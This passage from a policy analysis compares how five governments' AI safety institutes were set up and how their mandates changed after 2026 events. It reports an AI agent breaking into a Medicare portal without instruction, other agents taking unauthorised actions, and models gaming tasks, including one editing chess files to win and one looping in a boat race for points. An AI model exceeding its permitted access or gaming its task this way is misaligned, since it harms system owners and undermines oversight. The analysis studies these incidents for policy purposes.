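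Australia's example gives some idea of how much governments keep secret. In its papers on the institute, the department blacked out even the name of one attachment on national security grounds, and it made another such redaction directly after the lines on staff security and conflicts of interest. The government has also published 18 recommendations from its review of the OpenAI break-in but not the full report, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The full report may cover what officials expect of future models, or only which government computers are easiest to attack, which any government would keep secret.

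### Two readings of the French case

INESIA is the only one of the five with a defence body in charge, the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which advises the prime minister. The organisation chart in SGDSN's *Rapport d'activité 2024* includes units for non-proliferation, arms exports, state secrets and foreign interference online. SGDSN would be a strange choice to supervise an institute for consumer software, which suggests that the French government thought advanced AI might become a strategic danger and wanted people with security clearances and access to the prime minister to deal with it. The first task the government gave INESIA, analysing systemic risks in the field of national security, supports this interpretation.

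INESIA's design can also be read as a sign that the French government did not expect a strategic danger within a few years. The government created no new legal entity and published no budget, and Campus France describes INESIA's task as bringing together organisations "already in existence". A government that expected such a danger would probably have recruited a team for it. The LNE account of the launch gives equal place to national security and to public trust, which it calls "fundamental to the widespread adoption" of AI, and adds that INESIA has support from France 2030, the state's industrial investment plan.

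The defence secretariat's role is less surprising given which bodies the members belong to. ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency, has been part of the secretariat since the agency was created in 2009, as a committee record of the Assemblée nationale notes, and is by far its largest part. PEReN, the centre of expertise on digital regulation, depends on the Directorate General for Enterprise for its administration. The government may have chosen the members first and then put two of their parent bodies in charge. In that case, the secretariat has a leading role because France keeps its cyber experts there, regardless of what anyone thought about future AI.

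ANSSI's own work suggests a focus on conventional cybersecurity. ANSSI (2025) reported on an exercise, linked to the Paris summit, in which participants practised responding to a cyberattack on an AI system. The exercise drew on a risk analysis, signed by nineteen countries, that ANSSI had led with the other three members of INESIA (Inria, LNE and PEReN), the data protection authority and the defence ministry's AI agency. The analysis is about building confidence in AI by managing cyber risks, so ANSSI was mainly treating AI as a system to defend and was less concerned with how the AI itself behaves.

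CIANum, the French advisory council on AI and digital policy, seems to think the arrangement has been too slow. In *AI and Cybersecurity*, it urged people not to panic about AI, but also called for the "accelerated structuring" of a European system, built around INESIA and leading laboratories, for evaluating models. It probably would not have asked for this if INESIA were already a strong evaluator.

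The modest reading fits the public evidence better. France was the only founder to give AI safety to people who think about national security, and this departure from the British model deserves some weight. But a government can regard AI as strategic without expecting it to become very capable, because rivals might use it for spying or because it does not want to depend on American suppliers. Classified evaluations at the secretariat would change this assessment, but the public would not know if they existed.

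### Does the host predict the rest?

If host ministries determined what the institutes did, the three in industry or innovation ministries should resemble one another. The table compares them with the other two on the wording of their mandates, scored from 0 (no reference to frontier AI) to 3 (a duty to act on loss of control), and on the projects that clearly concern loss of control.

| Founder | Type of host | Wording of the mandate | Projects on loss of control |
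|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Industry | 0 to 1 | 1 of 9 |
| Canada | Innovation and industry | 2 | 3 of 13 |
| Australia | Industry | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| France | Defence and industry | 1 | None published separately |
| EU | Digital policy | 3 | 1 of 6 planned contracts |

The institutes in Japan, Canada and Australia have similar hosts, but their wording scores range from 0 to 2 and their share of projects on loss of control ranges from 11% to 100%. The host explains some smaller features. Japan's economy ministry wanted guides that companies could use, and the institute wrote them. France's co-lead probably accounts for the phrase "national security" in INESIA's first task, and the hacking data that France contributed to joint tests is consistent with its cybersecurity agency's involvement. The EU's high score comes from the AI Act, which would have applied in much the same way if the Commission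 had put the office in another directorate.

Five cases could not prove a link between hosts and features even if the pattern were perfect. If only one founder had some feature, such as a test for weapons, and hosts had nothing to do with it, there would still be a one in five chance that the founder was France, the only one with a defence host. Even with the best possible split, two founders against three, a perfect match between host and feature would occur by chance one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose two founders from five. Researchers usually want that chance to be one in twenty or lower before they take a pattern seriously. These calculations also assume that each founder decided independently, and governments that copied the British institute did not.

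## How the mandates changed after unexpected AI advances and incidents

Five founders are too few to show whether a feature such as the host ministry has any effect, but each founder can also be compared with itself at an earlier date. Between 2025 and 2026, Australia's population, host ministry and influence over American developers stayed much the same, while AI improved a great deal. If officials designed the five bodies around what they expected of AI, the mandates should have changed when AI surprised them.

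Several AI developments surprised governments in 2026. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Over the summer, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during tests. In August the British institute reported that agents had taken unauthorised actions during testing.

A government may respond to an unexpected AI advance or incident because its officials now expect AI to become more capable, or because a visible failure has embarrassed them and the public wants action. In the first case, officials would have reason to act on evidence of a new ability wherever it appeared, and to prepare for stronger systems than the one that caused the alarm. Officials responding only to embarrassment and public pressure would tend to wait for a failure at home and then write rules to address it.

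### The break-in at the Medicare statistics portal

Australia's failure was domestic and involved Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, has a public website for statistics on its use. In June 2026 OpenAI assigned an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament on 23 November.

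The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into the Medicare portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time. Some reports give the date as 18 June because it was still that day in California. According to OpenAI, the agent found that the server would carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files, then created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

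The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet called this "mis-aligned activity during an internet research task" in its terms of reference for the later review. It was a mild case of loss of control, because the agent broke in without being told to and nobody noticed in time to stop it.

OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of old agent tests and training runs. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and found the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learned of the incident on 19 September, three months after the break-in.

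The institute came last in that chain, which is awkward because its purpose is to give the government early knowledge of what advanced models do. It works with developers under memorandums whose terms are unpublished. Whether or not OpenAI had signed one, it chose to send its report to a public inbox.

In mid-July Charlton told the Sydney forum that the time to get ahead of deceptive AI was "while it's still confined to the testing lab", but an agent had broken into a government website more than three weeks earlier. He could not have known this, because OpenAI had not yet found the break-in in its own records. A government that depends on developers for information can have reasonable expectations about AI that are already out of date.

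### What the government had planned before it knew

Australian policy had already changed direction twice. In September 2024 the government opened a consultation on mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, and Ed Husic, then the responsible minister, said that Australians wanted stronger protections (Australian Government, 2024). It later dropped that idea and chose to update existing laws instead (AAP, *Cheating deceiving govt pledges to probe AI risks*). AI became much more capable over the same period, while the plans for regulating it became milder. If ministers had been setting policy by the capability they expected, we would expect the plans to have become stricter.

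In a July speech, Charlton still defended the use of existing laws, saying that sector regulators could apply "faster rules" because they already knew their fields. Within days of that speech, on 15 July, the prime minister took a more central approach. In *AI in Australia's interests* (Albanese, 2026), a speech at the University of Sydney, he announced a single set of mandatory national standards for AI and created the Office of AI in his own department.

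The mandatory standards he described that day covered where companies may build large data centres, how much power and water those centres use, and whether artists control the use of their work in AI training. He proposed no duty to test a model or to report its failures. He said the government did not want to "legislate for every possible eventuality or risk", because that might drive investment away, and he hoped to bring a bill to Parliament early in 2027. Five days later six ministers published a list of AI safety priorities (Rowland, Wells and colleagues, *AI Consumer safety priorities*) that dealt with harms to consumers, including young people. Baker McKenzie notes that a joint parliamentary committee on AI was in place on 20 August.

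The government already had a bill in preparation, a coordinating office and a parliamentary inquiry three weeks before OpenAI sent its email, so the break-in cannot explain any of them. Public unease may be part of the explanation. An ABC presenter asked Albanese whether voters' anxiety about jobs, communities and safety was driving the switch to central control (Albanese, *Television interview*). He answered that AI was changing people's lives anyway, and that a government could either let this happen "without any control or regulation" or shape it. He did not mention any particular ability he expected AI to gain.

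### Eighteen recommendations and six duties

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet published the review's terms of reference on 24 September, two weeks after the email. Reviewers were to judge whether Australia's laws, lines of responsibility and ways of sharing information suited an incident involving AI. They were to look at reporting rules, AI companies' obligations, criminal penalties and the defences of government networks. Their task did not include estimating how capable the next agents would be.

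The government published 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted all of them, but it kept the findings to itself. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes three:

- Recommendation 3 is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents.
- Recommendation 4 is to explore ways of encouraging timely reports, near misses included, for example by protecting companies that disclose them. Australia already has "Limited Use" protections of this kind.
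- Recommendation 8 is to consider changes to the criminal law, such as an offence for a developer that "fails to take reasonable steps" to prevent its model from causing harm.

Accepting advice to consider or explore something commits a government to little, so the acceptance of all 18 recommendations is weaker evidence of alarm than it seems. Recommendations 4 and 8 are also hard to combine, because a company that fears prosecution for what it might find has a reason not to search its records, and would then have nothing to report. OpenAI found the break-in only because it searched its own records. How ministers resolve this conflict will matter more than how many recommendations they accept.

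On the same day, Albanese announced a regulator and six duties for frontier developers, which Jacqueline So (2026) lists in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*. The table shows the duties alongside the June break-in and the nearest EU rule.

| Proposed Australian duty | Connection with the break-in | Nearest EU rule |
|---|---|---|
| Keep security controls at every stage of development and deployment | Close: the agent was internal and not on sale | Protection of models with systemic risk, with a disputed exemption before release |
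| Identify and reduce major risks | General | Assessment and reduction of systemic risks |
| Notify the government of incidents rapidly | Close: OpenAI waited 29 days after documenting the break-in | Reports of serious incidents |
| Allow independent assessment of models | General | Evaluation by the AI Office |
| Publish and maintain safety and security frameworks | General | Reports to the AI Office under the Code of Practice |
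| Adapt as standards and technology change | General | The Commission's duty to update the computing threshold |

Two of the six duties closely fit the June break-in. A rule that covers development would apply to an internal agent, but lawyers doubt that the EU's law does. The other four duties resemble ones the EU had already enacted, so a government could have copied them without forecasting AI capability itself.

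None of this is law yet. Although So reports that the government "has established" the regulator, Information Age more accurately describes a plan to introduce one. The government intends to put the duties in the standards bill that Albanese promised in July, and it still expects to introduce that bill in 2027. He had also told reporters after a meeting with state leaders that the national AI laws would come early in the new year (Albanese, *Press conference*). The break-in therefore added to the bill's contents but did not change its timetable. A government that had come to expect dangerous systems within months would have had a strong reason to introduce the safety duties earlier, separately from the bill.

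The penalties are also undecided. *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that ministers had given no details of the fines, and that it was unclear whether the June break-in had violated any Australian law. Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether it would have violated the proposed laws. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, quoted in Bot Mutiny, thinks fines will not work on such wealthy companies and wants their leaders to face criminal liability.

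### The institute as assessor

Officials said the AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments of models, according to Information Age. The institute would also help the new regulator with technical oversight, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*.

This is the largest change that any of the five governments has proposed to its body's position since the surprises of 2026. The institute can now test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. Under the proposal, the regulator could penalise a developer that refused an assessment. The institute itself would still not be a regulator, so Charlton's July description of it would remain accurate. If the bill also requires companies to report "misaligned behaviour", as The New Indian Express expects, Australia would move from level 1 to level 3 on the earlier scale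 for the wording of mandates, because somebody would have a duty to act on loss of control.

The institute may not have the money or staff to assess every frontier model on sale in Australia. The announcement does not seem to have included new funding for it, and its existing budget was meant for a smaller job, giving advice and testing models where it can. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked about the testers, "Where are those people in the plan?"

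Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, raised a different doubt. She said the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the supply chain for frontier AI, which means persuading companies to train models there, and she named copyright licensing as the main obstacle. Her argument is about leverage, since a company that trains its models in Sydney has more to lose from an Australian penalty than one that only sells subscriptions there. The argument also suits anyone who wants the investment for its own sake. The EU's experience suggests that a large market can give a regulator the same leverage without the data centres, but Australia's market is small.

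### What the other governments did

None of the other founding governments had to answer for a known break-in of its own, so their responses to the events of 2026 come closer to showing how a government reacts to news about capability alone.

Within Australia, the government responded to Mythos with advice. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* describes guidance from May 2026, in which the Department of Home Affairs warned that frontier AI was cutting the time attackers need from days to hours. The department urged agencies to fix neglected basics, such as the security steps that the Australian Signals Directorate already recommended, and told them that they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models" to stay protected. This is sound advice for an agency with outdated servers, but officials stated that they expected AI to change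 cyberattacks greatly and drew no conclusion from this about the institute or developers.

Japan's cabinet adopted its revised AI plan, which includes the stronger measures against cyberattacks, about three months after Mythos. The institute's guide on controlling agents came out in the same month, but it responded to agent products already on sale. The decision to expand the institute's staff dates from December 2025, so Mythos can't have caused it. Japan's government chose to strengthen the institute without waiting for a break-in, so Japan fits a forecast of growing risk better than Australia does.

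Canada belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership with Australia, Britain, New Zealand and the United States. In June 2026 the partners warned that AI was "fundamentally transforming" the threats to computer networks. Insurance Business' *Australia's spy agency co-signs an urgent AI cyber warning* calls this their most urgent warning on the subject. The Canadian institute did not change its published aims, which date from 2024. In May it had signed an agreement with the Australian institute, which Charlton said would give Australia access to shared testing methods and intelligence on the risks of advanced AI. Any larger Canadian response may have gone through the cyber security centre, which publishes little about its work on frontier models.

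In April, the month of the Mythos announcement, France's advisory council on AI and digital policy published its note on AI and cybersecurity, which called for faster work on evaluating models. The council can only advise, and no public decision to widen INESIA's tasks seems to have followed, although a change within the defence secretariat, which jointly leads INESIA, might not be public.

The EU changed its plans earlier, after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had contained no rules for general-purpose models. During 2023 legislators added the category of models with systemic risk, and they agreed the Act that December. The Commission founded the AI Office the following month. This is the clearest case among the five of officials changing legislation because AI had developed differently than they expected, and it took more than a year.

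The EU did not change the AI Office's tasks in 2026 because its law already left room for unexpected advances. Legislators had defined systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models at any given time, and had fixed in advance the August date when the enforcement powers took effect. When agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, the Commission could send formal questions and mention a possible recall without a new mandate. The unchanged text is therefore poor evidence that expectations about AI capability stayed the same.

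| Founder | Event | Official response | Delay | Effect on the body's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Mythos, April 2026 | Security advice to agencies, May | About 1 month | None |
| Australia | Break-in on 19 June 2026, reported on 10 September | Review opened 24 September; regulator and six duties announced 10 November | 14 and 61 days after the report | Proposed: assess models for the regulator |
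| Japan | Mythos, April 2026 | Revised national AI plan, 14 July | About 3 months | Growth already decided in 2025 |
| Canada | Mythos, April 2026 | Five Eyes warning, June | About 2 months | Published aims unchanged |
| France | Mythos, April 2026 | Advisory council's note, April | Under 1 month | No public decision apparent |
| EU | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Agreement on the AI Act, December 2023; AI Office, January 2024 | 13 to 14 months | Office founded to enforce the new rules |
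| EU | Agent break-ins, summer 2026 | Formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic; recall warning, 11 September | Within the same summer | None needed |

The order of events does not prove that one caused another. Ministries in Tokyo and advisers in Paris had been working on AI security before April, and the table would look much the same if Mythos had only hastened documents that were nearly finished. The effect of the British institute's August report is even harder to judge, because governments heard about the break-ins in the same weeks.

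How long governments took to respond depended heavily on the type of response. Advice took a month or two. Australia took two months to announce a regulator and does not plan to introduce the bill until early 2027. Parliament then has to pass it, and the regulator has to hire staff. Charlton expected rules to go out of date within a year. A government that believes this has to build its powers before it needs them or, as the EU did, write them in terms that adjust as the technology changes. Australia is trying the second approach with its sixth duty, to adapt as standards change.

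### What leaders said they expected

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, made the most definite forecast of any of the five founders' leaders. In May 2025 she told a budget conference in Brussels that when the EU negotiated its current long-term budget, people had thought AI would not approach human reasoning until around 2050, and that the Commission now expected this in 2026.

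Her forecast had no visible effect on the AI Office, whose tasks came from a law passed a year earlier. In the months after the forecast, the Commission proposed delaying parts of that law, though not the rules for the strongest models. She made the forecast while arguing that the next budget should be flexible because nobody could predict technology over seven years, and a dramatic change in the forecast suited that argument. "Human reasoning" also has no agreed test, so nobody could have held her to the forecast at the end of 2026.

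Charlton's speech of July 2026 was more careful about evidence and gave no date. He described three examples of systems that did what people had asked for rather than what they meant. In 2016 an AI trained by OpenAI to play a boat-racing game learned to circle a lagoon collecting points without finishing the race. In 2025 a leading model losing to a strong chess engine changed the files that stored the pieces' positions, having reasoned that its task was "not necessarily to win fairly". The third example was the blackmail experiment, and he said that it was a simulation and that nobody had seen such behaviour in the real world.

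He concluded from these that unaligned systems should not get into critical infrastructure, saying, "We do not let aircraft fly without airworthiness certification." Aircraft makers need a certificate before they can sell a plane, so the comparison implies approval in advance. His government had no such scheme, and he was speaking for an institute with no legal powers. Under the duties announced in November, a developer would have to allow an assessment but still would not have to wait for permission.

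In a speech that same week, Prime Minister Albanese compared AI with social media, civil aviation and genetics, whereas Charlton had said it was unlike earlier machines because it extends human decision-making. Albanese told a story about persuading bank customers in the 1980s to trust cash machines, and pointed to high graduate employment and a growing number of software jobs. He also said that the question was no longer whether AI would transform the economy. The strongest expectation he expressed was a quotation from the National Defence Strategy, which names AI and machine learning as having "the most significant potential for technological disruption" in the years ahead. That wording is broad enough to cover both disruption on the scale of the cash machine and disruption from systems that people cannot control.

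Ministers in the other three countries were less explicit. In Japan, the closest statements came from officials, in the institute's remark on the speed of change and the Cabinet Office chart that shows "AGI" as a milestone without defining it. The Canadian briefing note of 2024 called the growth of capabilities unpredictable and so gave no forecast. French ministers spoke of trust and possible risks.

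These statements do not match the mandates well. Von der Leyen made the boldest forecast and her Commission has the strongest mandate, but it received that mandate before she made the forecast. Charlton gave the fullest account of loss of control, but the mandate of the institute he spoke for does not mention it. Japan's chart mentions AGI, but its institute has the plainest founding remit of the five. This mismatch suggests that leaders' forecasts did not drive the design of the bodies.

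### Revised forecasts or a reaction to one incident

The November announcement shows some signs of a real change in expectations. Albanese called the direct effects of the break-in minor but said that "in other areas there might be more serious implications". Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, wanted to be sure that "when this happens, the reporting occurs and occurs immediately", which implies that he expected more such incidents. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) quotes the defence minister, Richard Marles, as saying that AI "will only grow as part of our lives". Four of the six duties also concern risks that the Medicare agent did not pose.

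However, the government had known about these capabilities since April and had responded with advice on passwords and patches. Anyone who had read its May guidance would not have been surprised that an AI system could break into badly defended websites. In October, security researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language, and several government sites went offline for urgent repairs. Burke did not mention that episode when he announced the new measures, although it was arguably better evidence of what AI could now do to government computers. Ministers also objected repeatedly to the company's delay in reporting.

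An invented example shows how much weight each part of the record deserves. Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that Australian ministers raised their expectations of AI after Mythos. Suppose also that 40% of governments with raised expectations would have proposed safety duties for developers by early September, compared with only 10% of other governments. Australia proposed none in the five months before the email, so the estimate falls to 40%. Now suppose that 70% of governments with raised expectations would announce a regulator within two months of hearing about a break-in at home, and that 60% of the others would too, because voters expect it. Australia did announce one, but this raises the estimate only to about 44%, slightly below where it started.

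The remaining possibility is that the break-in itself changed ministers' minds. If it did, they probably learned more about control than about capability. The agent used an ordinary hacking method. The new facts were that an agent doing routine research chose to break in when it met an obstacle, and that its developer took 54 days to find out. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the parliamentary committee in October and described new internal measures for dealing with rogue agents. Someone who heard that evidence could reasonably lose confidence in developers' supervision without changing their view of how intelligent the next model will be. Rules requiring developers to report incidents promptly and undergo outside assessment are the natural response to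 that loss of confidence.

A rise in expected capability would also call for more testers and more computing power at the institute that does the assessing. The next federal budget will show whether ministers are willing to pay for them.
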